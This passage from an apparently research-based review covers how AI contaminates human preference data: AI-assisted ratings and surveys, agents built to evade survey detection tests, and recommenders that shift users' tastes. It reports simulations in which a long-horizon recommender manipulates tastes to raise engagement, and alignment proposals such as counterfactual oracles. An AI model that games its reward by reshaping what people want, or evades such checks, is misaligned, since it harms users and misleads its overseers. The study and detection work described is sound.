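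METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had taken part in its earlier study and by 4% for new recruits. Neither result was clearly different from zero, and METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger. It believes the refusals were mainly due to developers' higher expectations of AI, but its cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed.

People who refuse to go without AI advice could distort a preference baseline in the same way. Suppose advice raises jazz plays by 20 percentage points for 40 heavy users and by 5 points for 60 light users, an average of 11 points. If half of the heavy users refuse, the average among the remaining users is 8.75 points, so the study underestimates the influence.

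METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would reduce developers' selection of tasks but probably make even more of them refuse to take part.

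## Keeping AI out of ratings and surveys

The developers in METR's study openly declined to work without AI. People who rate chatbot answers or fill in surveys at home can use AI without telling anyone, and some projects deliberately show them AI suggestions. Either way, an AI's opinion can enter the data as if it were a person's.

### How ratings train and test language models

Developers typically collect the preference signals that train a chatbot by showing someone a prompt and two answers and asking which is better. Much of this is paid work, but *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that ChatGPT also asks its users to pick between two responses. To test a model, developers often have people label a set of texts, then check how closely the model's labels match.

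Keeping AI out of ratings means preventing raters from letting an AI choose for them. A rater who reads two chatbot answers about a sore throat and picks the clearer one has made their own choice, so seeing AI output doesn't in itself contaminate the rating. But if the rater pastes both answers into another chatbot and copies its verdict, the rating records that chatbot's preference. Preventing this still leaves a selection effect, because raters can only compare the answers they are shown.

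Fact-checking falls somewhere in between. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a preference dataset that prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and whose annotators could consult search engines and leading chatbots. Someone who prefers correct answers may need help recognizing one. But when the question is whether an answer is too blunt, there is no fact to check, and the AI's help is more likely to replace the rater's taste. The raters in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) had to commit to their own choice before seeing an AI analysis.

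### Suggestions on subjective labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the clearest test of AI suggestions, an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Annotators could give each excerpt several of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

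A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw labels from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- a list headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- labels already highlighted on the answer form

Annotators took longer with the suggestions. They averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them, 66 with the highlighted labels, and 78 or 79 with the two lists. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but did no better on questions that tested their understanding.

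They also largely adopted the suggestions, whether or not the heading mentioned AI. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose, by how many of the five had to agree.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

This changed which personal motivations for vaccine decisions seemed common among New Yorkers. Without suggestions, annotators found "Basing decisions on data" in four excerpts, making it the rarest. With the plain list, they found it in 19, tying it for second most common.

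Annotators also moved their labels towards suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1, though less strongly. Schroeder and colleagues caution that experts, or people who know the community, might resist the suggestions more than crowdworkers did. Agreement among the annotators was low to medium even in a trial without AI, so the suggestions had plenty of room to influence the labels, as is often the case with preferences between chatbot answers.

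### Scoring a model against labels it influenced

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels, using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's labels that the human majority also assigned, and R is the share of the majority's labels that the model also assigned. Both comparisons used the same GPT-4 labels.

| Label | F1 against unassisted labels | F1 against GPT-4-assisted labels |
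|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The largest increase in the score was 0.56. GPT-4 may have drawn annotators' attention to labels they had missed, which would make some of the new labels better than the old ones. But the score can't show this, because GPT-4 influenced the labels it is scored against. Its score rises whenever annotators follow it, whether it is right or wrong.

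Circular scoring can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose annotators label 100 posts as rude or not rude. Model A agrees with their unassisted labels on 60 posts and model B on 70, and the two models' mistakes are unrelated. If the annotators see A's suggestions and switch to A's label on half of the 40 posts where they would have disagreed, A's agreement rises to 80 posts and B's falls to about 62.

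| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with unassisted labels | 60% | 70% |
| Agreement after annotators see A's suggestions | 80% | 62% |

A developer who relied on the second row would choose the worse model. Training a new model on the assisted labels would also teach it some of A's judgements as if they were human judgements.

Using suggestions from a different model would not fully solve this, because models tend to resemble each other. Llama's F1 was 0.44 against the unassisted annotators' labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's.

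Agreement between annotators, which researchers commonly treat as a sign of reliable data, is no safeguard either, because people who follow the same suggestions will agree more. With the highlighted labels, all five annotators backed 38% of GPT-4's labels, up from 8%. A company that selects raters for high agreement could end up favouring those who copy the same chatbot.

The remedy is to set aside a random sample of each assisted batch as a control set, have people label it without seeing suggestions, and score models only on that sample. Labelers can see suggestions for the rest of the batch, and comparing label frequencies in the two parts shows how far the suggestions shifted them. With 200 control items, the standard error of a 40% agreement rate is about 3.5 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a jump to 80%, but a label that belongs on 2% of items will appear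 only about four times.

If AI suggestions don't save annotators time, the control set adds less work than one might expect. It needs separate annotators because people who have seen many suggestions may keep following the same pattern without them. The control set can be used to estimate only the average shift, not to identify which assisted labels are contaminated, and it fails if its annotators secretly use AI themselves.

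### How often people use AI unasked

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an early study, used typing records and a text classifier to estimate that 33–46% of the work it collected on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, was AI-assisted. But the task was to summarize medical abstracts, which suits a chatbot far better than a question about one's opinions.

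The most direct newer measurement comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (Guntuku, 2026), which matched 712,930 submissions on a research platform to chat histories donated by workers who used ChatGPT every week. Only 1% of the submissions involved AI assistance, with no detectable rise over more than three years. But 68% of these workers had used AI assistance in a submission at least once, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

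This explains much of the disagreement between headline figures. In a study of about 800 people on the survey platform Prolific, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third reported using language models in some of their survey work. The rate per survey could still be very low. Guntuku's figure could be too low, though, because ChatGPT histories don't include questions asked of other chatbots, and people who cheat often may not donate their histories.

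Other studies have to infer AI use from traces. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in summer 2025. They flagged people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared keystrokes with final answers for 928 people on Prolific that same summer. A Prolific-funded study, covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, used Prolific's own detection tool.

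Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, did the most to establish an error rate. They tried 12 tests on AI agents, which can complete a whole survey by themselves, and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They rejected seven tests because agents nearly always passed them or too many humans failed. The other five checked for unnatural typing, knowledge few humans have, a poor score from Google's reCAPTCHA, and whether respondents followed two instructions written in invisible text.

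| Study | Share flagged | Known errors of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Guntuku | 1% of submissions | Misses other chatbots |
| Retraction Watch, on Prolific's study | Under 1% at 12 companies, 16% on MTurk | Caught 125 of 125 AI-completed surveys and flagged none of 124 human ones |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | 6% on Prolific, 9–20% on five other platforms, 41% on MTurk | Flagged 2.4% of people tested in person |
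| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | About 9% on Prolific | Can't tell AI from other outsourcing |
| Xu and Malkin | 8% on Prolific, 84% on MTurk | No confirmed cases to check against |

If the five tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of humans, Prolific's 6% failure rate implies that about 3.7% of its respondents were agents, and MTurk's 41% implies about 40%. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. People at home may also fail the tests for other reasons, such as pasting in something they looked up. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who built an agent that could pass as a survey respondent, objects that outsiders can't verify Prolific's figures because the company has not released its tool to them.

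MTurk is the worst of these sources, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. On the better platforms, a single-digit rate of AI use seems likely in surveys with open questions.

The keystroke study estimates that even this much undetected cheating can shrink measured effects by 10% and raise the sample size a study needs by up to 30%. A larger sample does not help when AI answers all lean one way. If people split evenly between two options and 9% of the responses come from a chatbot that always picks the first, that option will get 54.5% however many people take part. The lean may also be hard to predict. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI-generated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some views look nearly universal.

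Removing suspicious responses can introduce bias. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked people how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Excluding flagged responses lowered the MTurk average to 1.22. Some of the excluded responses may have come from real people who use AI because they see nothing wrong with it, and the average should include their opinions.

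### Requests, blocked pasting and typing records

Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected use on Prolific fell from 8% to zero when participants were asked to agree not to use AI, but with 50 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Denison (2023), in *LLM use in research*, describes an earlier experiment in which simple measures cut use by almost half. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, warn that asking people not to use AI might also give them the idea of using it.

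Requests also work on some AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to complete each version of the survey 30 times. The table shows how often they finished.

| Survey version | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17 | 0 | 21 |
| Asks people not to use AI | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Blocks pasting | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini refused every time because the consent form called for human answers. These results depend on how the companies trained their agents, so a different agent or a later version might comply.

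Blocking paste worked less well with people. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Another 13.7% left no typing data, probably because they had disabled the blocking code. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes that such controls can also shut out people who rely on assistive technology.

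Xu and Malkin therefore recommend letting participants paste text and recording when they do. This catches pasting, the easiest method, but misses anyone who retypes an answer or asks a chatbot what to think and then writes in their own words. It also requires participants to accept surveillance.

Reading the answers does not reliably reveal AI use. Two raters in the same study missed 11 participants whom the typing records and self-reports had flagged. Completion speed is also a poor clue. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. Yet of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use in their data, 64% cited unusually fast completion.

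The bigger problem for preference ratings is that the answer is often a single click, with no text to analyze. Half of the assisted submissions in Guntuku's study involved fixed answer options, which the platform's AI detector does not cover. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs no text. The organization has a language model label the same items, then checks whether workers' answers still agree with each other after accounting for the model's labels. Two people who both read a post will tend to notice some of the same things the model missed, so their answers will agree more than the model's labels would predict. Answers copied from the model won't show this extra agreement.

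This test should work best where raters see the same qualities in an item. On matters of pure preference, it could wrongly flag honest raters with unusual tastes as cheats, because their ratings may have little in common with anyone else's.

### Checks on attention and identity

A traditional attention check, such as "select 'disagree' for this item", is meant to catch careless people, and language models pass it easily. It can still catch some AI users by accident. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67% of suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin think the suspected users had AI do the writing and clicked through the rest without reading.

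Open questions can be more revealing. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the other participants did. This advantage won't last if cheats learn which questions to expect. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had an expert who knew all the tests in advance build an agent to evade them. It evaded the four it attempted, leaving out only reCAPTCHA. Each survey took the agent 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, for a payment of $1. This is unprofitable for now, but cheaper AI could make it profitable.

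Identity checks address fake and duplicate accounts. The pollster Mercer (2026) found in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data, but that no single method works reliably. According to *Pew finds no simple way to remove bogus respondents from online polls* (2026), the study tested attention checks, automated prescreening and matching to voter files on 11,114 US adults. The survey was from November 2024 and covered all kinds of bogus respondents, not just AI.

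Verifying an account also doesn't establish who is using it. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training work, which pays far more in Europe than in poorer countries. Even the rightful owner can consult a chatbot.

### Supervised sessions and offline recruitment

Watching people answer is the surest way to keep them from using AI. Researchers can do this in person or over a video call, and exam-style software that locks the browser is a cheaper approximation. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tested 211 people in person, and needed them as a reference group to interpret every other figure. An organization could similarly check a much larger online sample against a small supervised one.

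Supervision takes staff time and limits who can take part. Andrew Gordon, lead author on Prolific's study, argues that in-person samples are typically less diverse than online ones. If the two samples differ in age or education, a gap between their answers may have nothing to do with AI. People may also answer less frankly with someone watching.

Some pollsters instead recruit panels offline, for example by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and then survey the members online. This stops people from joining with dozens of accounts, which removes most of the opportunity for organized fraud. But members still answer alone and could use AI. It is unclear how much less they use it, because most published measurements come from platforms that people sign up for themselves.

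Neither method removes AI's lasting effects on people's preferences. A supervised rater who has used a chatbot daily for two years may have come to prefer answers like the chatbot's.

### Rules for paid raters

AI companies have an interest in keeping AI out of their ratings, but publish little about how they do it. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) finds that Meta described screening tests for its data labellers in 2023 but did not make clear whether the tests applied to the people who supplied preferences. Meta gave no information about how many labellers it used or who they were, and its later papers added no details.

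More is known about OpenAI because of leaks. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve the company's models. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors. One document includes this instruction for contractors who review others' work: "Do not use AI detection tools, or AI yourself." It describes detectors as unreliable and extends the ban to Grammarly and translation software. Reviewers are supposed to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not explain their suspicions, since doing so would help people hide their AI use.

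Two contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said this happened "all the time". Mercor, a company that supplies some of these workers, says its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Neither the documents nor the statement includes a detection rate, so the share of AI-supplied verdicts that gets through is unknown. Reviewers look for clues such as repetitive wording and odd punctuation, which can appear in written comments but not in a bare choice between two answers.

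Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Those ratings were worthless as evidence of anyone's preferences, even though no AI was involved in making them.

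## Estimating and subtracting the system's influence

The designs described so far all depend on collecting some cleaner data. A company with years of contaminated records and no clean ones may prefer to model the system's influence and subtract it. This doesn't make the service worse for anyone, and it can cover periods without experiments. But the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about that influence.

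### Deconvolving a table of ratings

Deconvolution means undoing a distortion whose form is known, as when software sharpens a photograph using a description of how the lens blurs. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, apply the idea to a single snapshot of a ratings table, with a row for each person, a column for each item and no dates. They treat the observed ratings as the sum of two tables:

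R_obs = R_true + R_recom

R_true holds people's own preferences, including any influence from friends and advertising, and R_recom is what the recommender added. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible to solve without strong assumptions, because any single rating could belong to either table. They make five:

1. The recommender suggests items similar to those a person already rates highly, and people's responses feed into the next round. In symbols, R_obs = R_true + H ⊙ (R_obs S). S records how similar each pair of items is, and H contains a 1 wherever someone followed a suggestion and agreed with it. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two tables entry by entry.
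2. Nobody knows H without interviewing people, so a probability takes its place.
3. The recommender hardly changes each person's average rating or the spread of each item's ratings.
4. A single constant, α, describes the influence in every round, so later rounds matter less and less.
5. The influence is weak enough for all the rounds to add up to a finite total.

After some rescaling, the equation becomes

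R_obs = R_true (I + αM + α²M² + …) = R_true (I − αM)⁻¹

Here M measures the similarity between items in the true ratings, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a table unchanged. The unknown R_true also determines M, but a standard technique called singular value decomposition gets around this. It breaks a ratings table into patterns, such as "people who like jazz also like blues", and gives each pattern a strength, σ. In this model the recommender changes only the strengths:

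σ_obs = σ_true / (1 − α σ_true²)

Solving for the true strength gives

σ_true = −1/(2α σ_obs) + √(1/(4α² σ_obs²) + 1/α)

If α is 1, a pattern with a true strength of 0.5 has a strength of 0.67 in the log, and one with a true strength of 0.9 has a strength of 4.74. The recommender exaggerates strong patterns the most, and deconvolution shrinks them back. The amount of shrinkage depends on α, which must be supplied to the formula. The table shows the true strengths calculated for these two logged patterns under four assumed values of α.

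| Assumed α | Stronger pattern | Weaker pattern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | 4.74 | 0.67 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.28 | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.56 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 |

Every row fits the same log perfectly. Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 for all their real data because it gives the sharpest contrast between observed and deconvolved ratings. That choice is reasonable for detecting influence, but it does not measure how strong the influence was.

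In simulations with 1,000 users and 100 items, the method was good at identifying the ratings the recommender had caused, but it did worse when α was small. Sinha and colleagues then calculated the share of ratings in real datasets that showed signs of influence.

| Dataset | Source of influence | Share of ratings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes) | None | 4–5% |
| MusicLab (songs), download counts hidden | None | 11% |
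| MusicLab, download counts shown | Other users' downloads | 15% |
| Netflix | Recommender | 27% |
| MovieLens, three versions | Recommender | 28–38% |

The order is as expected, but part of the gap may come from the size of the datasets, since Jester has at most 140 jokes and the Netflix data has nearly 17,000 titles. The 11% for songs without download counts suggests a fair number of false alarms.

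Sinha and colleagues think Netflix scored lower than MovieLens because its recommendations matched people's tastes better. If so, a low score could mean either that a recommender had little influence or that it had a lot but mostly reinforced people's existing tastes.

None of these datasets records which ratings the recommender caused, so the remaining checks can only test whether the estimates are plausible. For example, in 31 of 40 television shows with several seasons, the estimated influence was greater for the first season than for the second. This fits the idea that recommendations mostly introduce people to a show and that people then continue watching on their own.

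### Adjusting for past recommendations

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, use information that deconvolution ignores. Past ratings affect the next recommendations only through the recommender's current estimates of people's tastes. The company has those estimates, so it can work out how likely each recommendation was. The resulting method, *causal adjustment for feedback loops*, extends inverse propensity weighting to a recommender that keeps retraining:

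1. The recommender shows some initial items with known probabilities.
2. It collects ratings and estimates everyone's tastes.
3. From these estimates, it calculates the probability of showing each item to each person, and draws the next recommendations.
4. It gives each new rating a weight, which is larger if the recommendation was unlikely.
5. It updates the weights of the older ratings, estimates tastes again from all the weighted ratings and returns to step 3.

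The older weights need updating because many recommenders never show a person the same item twice. Once an item has appeared, its probability for that person drops to zero, and ordinary weighting no longer works. For a system that makes one recommendation at a time, the weight is

W = N/(N − s) × [(t − s) + (N − t)/(N − s + 1) × 1/p]

N is the number of possible pairs of a person and an item, s is the step at which this pair came up, t is the current step, and p is the probability of the recommendation. With ten possible pairs and five steps completed, a rating from step 2 gets a weight of 5.1 if the recommendation had a 50% chance and 17.6 if it had a 5% chance. If the system had chosen uniformly at random, every rating would have a weight of 10.

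Krauth and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. In one, 3,000 users each rated 20 recommended items, and a model trained on those ratings predicted how they would rate 20 random ones. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 9%, from 2.001 to 1.818. The best earlier correction reduced it to 1.896.

In two other simulations, the adjustment also improved predictions, but a model trained on responses to uniformly random items usually did better. The adjustment made different users' recommendations less alike in a simulation based on MovieLens ratings, but more alike in one based on Chaney and colleagues' model. Training on random items made them more alike in the second simulation too, so the feedback loop can't have been the main cause of the similarity.

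The adjustment removes selection effects but not changes in taste. For recommenders that never repeat an item, the proof assumes that a person would respond to an item the same way at any time. The underlying causal diagram has arrows from both tastes and recommendations to ratings, but none from recommendations to tastes. Krauth and colleagues say the method could accommodate tastes that vary over time. This extension would track a listener's growing interest in jazz without showing whether the recommender had caused it.

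### Simulating how tastes would have moved

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to model lasting change directly. A log records choices rather than tastes, so they assume a formula in which the more a person values an item, the more likely they are to pick it from a list. They then train a neural network on past lists and choices to estimate each person's next tastes. Training adjusts the network until the formula, applied to those estimates, reproduces the choices people made.

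The trained network can simulate how a person would respond to a recommender that nobody has used yet. At each step, the new recommender produces a list, the network simulates the person's choice from it, and the simulation adds both to the person's history. A variant for people whose tastes may already have changed first infers their original tastes from their later choices, then simulates forwards under a different system. This variant is meant to estimate what they would want if the original system had never influenced them.

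To judge the result, Carroll and colleagues compare it with *natural preference shifts*, which they define as the path a person's tastes would take under a recommender that picks at random. The distance between the two paths is

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · v_t]

x_t is the item a person chooses at time t under the new system, written as a list of numbers. Their tastes at that time, also written as lists, are u_t under the new system and v_t under the random one. The dot combines a taste list with the item list to give the item's value to the person, the same way a recommender predicts a score. E is an average over possible outcomes, and Σ adds up all the time steps. D is how much more people value what they choose than they would with the tastes a random recommender would have given them.

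Suppose a listener values jazz at 0.8 and folk at 0.2 under the new system, but would have valued both at 0.5 under the random one. Each jazz choice adds 0.3 to D, so ten of them give a distance of 3. But each folk choice subtracts 0.3, so someone who chose both equally often would have a distance of zero despite a large change in taste. The measure is best at detecting systems that change people's tastes to suit what they are offered.

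Carroll and colleagues compared a short-horizon system, which maximizes engagement at each step, with a long-horizon one, which plans ahead to maximize total engagement. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, measured against three sets of tastes.

| Tastes used to judge the choices | Short-horizon system | Long-horizon system |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
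| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 9.69 | 6.33 |

The long-horizon system scored 35% worse overall, but a company that looked only at engagement would have rated it 31% better. It had moved people towards tastes that were easy to satisfy, and the items they ended up choosing were worth nothing by their original standards.

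The users were simulated because a real person's tastes can't be observed directly to check an estimate of them. Their behaviour followed an economic theory in which people adopt tastes that are convenient to hold, and Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would gain by shifting tastes. The 35% figure therefore shows that the measure can detect manipulation, but not how often or how strongly real recommenders manipulate people.

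Those scores also rely on the simulated users' true rules, which a real company would not have. When the learned network was used in place of those rules, the long-horizon system's total rose from 6.33 to 8.91, and the distance D fell from about 8.6 to 3.5. The system still ranked below one trained to avoid shifting tastes, but the network detected less than half of the influence.

### Demand without recommendations at Netflix

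The most convincing test on real people comes from Netflix. Zielnicki and colleagues model the value of each of about 7,000 titles to a user on a given day as

value = taste + recommendation bonus + chance

The model estimates taste from everything the person has watched. The bonus from being recommended depends on the title and on how prominently the homepage displays it. Netflix shows some titles partly at random to learn about them, which helps the model separate the bonus from taste. Setting the bonus to zero gives an estimate of what people would watch without a recommendation.

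Netflix tested the model by making some kinds of titles more prominent and others less prominent for five weeks, in eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of where viewing would go had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual results.

According to the model, recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it. This general boost explains only 6.8% of the gap in viewing between users who receive a recommendation and average users who don't. Another 41.9% comes from recommending titles to people who respond more strongly to recommendations.

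That second figure depends partly on the form of the model, which gives everyone the same bonus for a given title in a given position. If no other titles were available, a bonus of 1.1 would raise the chance of watching from 1.8% to 5.2% for an uninterested person, but from 27% to 52% for a fairly interested one. The model would predict this difference without any data on how the two kinds of people respond. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't capture individual differences in responsiveness.

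The model also calculates taste from a viewing history that earlier recommendations helped to create. If years of recommendations have led someone to like crime dramas, the model treats that as their taste. It therefore estimates what people would watch if recommendations stopped today, not what they would watch if Netflix had never recommended anything.

### Different explanations of the same log

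Suppose a service puts a "picked for you" label on every jazz record, and a listener plays 60% of them. At least three explanations could account for the listener's behavior.

| Explanation | Play rate in the log | If the service hid the label | Similar people who never had the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listener has always liked jazz this much | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The label adds 10 points | 60% | 50% | 50% |
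| The system permanently raised the listener's taste by 10 points | 60% | 60% | 50% |

The log is the same in every row, so a method that uses only the log needs an assumption to tell the rows apart. Ten years of the same data would make the estimate more precise but would not show where the 60% came from.

Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, prove a general version of this for models that divide a person's preferences into a stable part and a part that varies with circumstances. If the model can take any form, one can move some of the variation from one part to the other and adjust the rest to compensate without changing any predicted choice, so no amount of data can determine the correct division. They consider circumstances such as time and place, not a recommender's influence, but the same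 reasoning applies.

Wang and colleagues get a unique answer by restricting the form of their model. The restricted model ranked items better than 13 other models on three datasets, which is good evidence that it predicts well. But a different division of the same preferences could predict equally well, so the result does not confirm theirs. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty, that several sets of tastes can produce the same choices. In their simulations, the mathematical form they chose for tastes happened to be enough to recover roughly the right ones.

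*Separating and Learning Latent Confounders to Enhancing User Preferences Modeling* (Xu, Xu and Yang, 2023) assumes that the previous recommender's influence is unrelated to the user's own preferences. The method trains a model to find patterns in the ratings that don't depend on who the user is, and treats those patterns as influence. This suits a promotion that everyone sees. But a personalized recommender sends jazz to people who already like jazz, so its influence is closely related to their tastes, and the method will probably mistake much of it for taste.

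Xu and colleagues support their approach with a dataset called Reasoner, in which 1,000 users rated items and also said whether they truly liked them. Users said they liked many of the items with negative ratings. However, Xu and colleagues counted anything below four stars as negative, and plenty of people give three stars to a film they like. The data also don't show that a recommender caused the mismatch.

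### A random recommender as the baseline

Even a perfect model of how tastes change needs a baseline to compare them with. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is a person who knows everything on offer and chooses freely. They use random lists as a practical substitute, which at least prevent the system from steering anyone. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues instead defined influence relative to a system that does nothing.

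The two baselines can differ considerably, because random recommendations also influence people. If the Netflix estimate is right, even a randomly chosen title gets about three times as many viewers when it appears prominently on the homepage. Random lists also show more of whatever is most common in the catalogue. In the 2022 simulation, tastes also shifted under the random recommender, but in the opposite direction from the other systems. Some of the measured distance between the systems may therefore come from the random lists.

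People also probably wouldn't use a random recommender for long, given how little of each random video Kuaishou's users watched. Without a useful recommender, most listeners would presumably turn to friends, radio or search, all of which would shape their tastes in other ways. A random recommender is therefore a reasonable baseline for measuring the effects of personalization, but a poor guide to what people would want with no system at all.

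Distance from any of these baselines is not necessarily bad either, since a system that helped someone discover a lifelong love of opera could also score badly.

### How a little clean data helps

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when records can be used to separate the effect of a prediction from the reasons behind it. In one of their examples, a lender charges higher interest to people whom a model predicts will default, which makes them more likely to default. Predictions that change what they predict are called *performative predictions*. If the model always makes the same prediction for the same kind of borrower, the records generally can't show how much of the default rate the prediction caused. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls this problem an important obstacle in practice.

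Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the separation is possible:

- The predictions contain some randomness.
- The predictions come in steps. If a service labels every record with a predicted play rate above 70%, records at 69% and 71% should appeal to people about equally, so a sudden jump in plays at the cut-off must come from the label.
- The predictive model is much more complicated than the real relationship between people's characteristics and their behaviour, so its quirks act rather like random variation.

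In every case, the company must have recorded the predictions at the time. The theory also assumes that predictions don't change the characteristics they rely on. A recommender that uses people's listening history breaks this assumption, because it influences that history.

The table of explanations shows which clean data would help in the case of the jazz listener. Hiding the label at random would show whether it adds 10 points. If it doesn't, a holdout group that never had the system would show whether tastes have changed. For either test, 400 listeners would be enough. With one offer to each, unlabelled in the first test, the standard error of the play rate is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to tell 50% from 60%.

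These samples still show only averages, not whether one particular listener has changed.

Clean data can also replace some of a model's assumptions. A company could choose the α that brings its deconvolved ratings closest to ratings from people who never used the recommender. It could test a network like Carroll and colleagues' by showing random lists to some users for a few months and comparing their choices with the network's predictions. The Kuaishou study used random videos to correct a much larger ordinary log, which suggests that even a small sample can help a lot. But the sample has to be free of the influence being measured, so random items shown to long-time users won't help measure lasting change.

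### The cost of relying on a model

Users give up very little with these methods. Deconvolution needs only one matrix calculation on existing data. Krauth and colleagues' adjustment changes only the training weights, but the recommender has to choose items with known probabilities, so it will sometimes show a less promising one. A small company may have too little data. When Zielnicki and colleagues fitted their model to about 1% of their sample of two million users, it explained nearly 60% less of the variation in the experiment than the full model did.

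The bigger problem is that the service may subtract the wrong amount. Suppose the listener has always liked jazz, but the service assumes that 10 of the 60 points come from its own influence. It will offer less jazz than the listener wants. It can't detect the mistake from the listener's later choices, because the listener will keep playing 60% of the jazz offered and the service will keep subtracting 10 points. If the service wrongly assumes that it has no influence, it will treat the whole 60% as the listener's own taste, and it can't detect that mistake from the log either.

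The company that runs the recommender usually chooses these assumptions too, and it may prefer to believe that it has little influence. It could at least publish its estimates under several values of α or several baselines, so that outsiders can see how much they depend on the assumptions.

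## Training AI only on outcomes it did not affect

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry that an AI rewarded for how people respond may get more reward by changing what people want than by providing it. They have proposed keeping the AI's influence out of its training signal from the start, instead of estimating that influence afterwards. Most of these proposals exist only as mathematics or small simulations, and they usually concern systems far more capable than recommenders.

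### Counterfactual oracles

An *oracle* is an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. It can still affect the world, because people read its answers and act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which learns only from answers that nobody reads. With an erasure rate of 1%, one episode goes as follows:

1. Someone asks a question whose answer a computer can check later, such as how much profit a company will make next quarter.
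2. The oracle produces an answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer.
4. In 99% of episodes, the software gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then does it show people the answer.
5. In the other 1%, the software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true figure, F, and rewards the oracle according to how close it was.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

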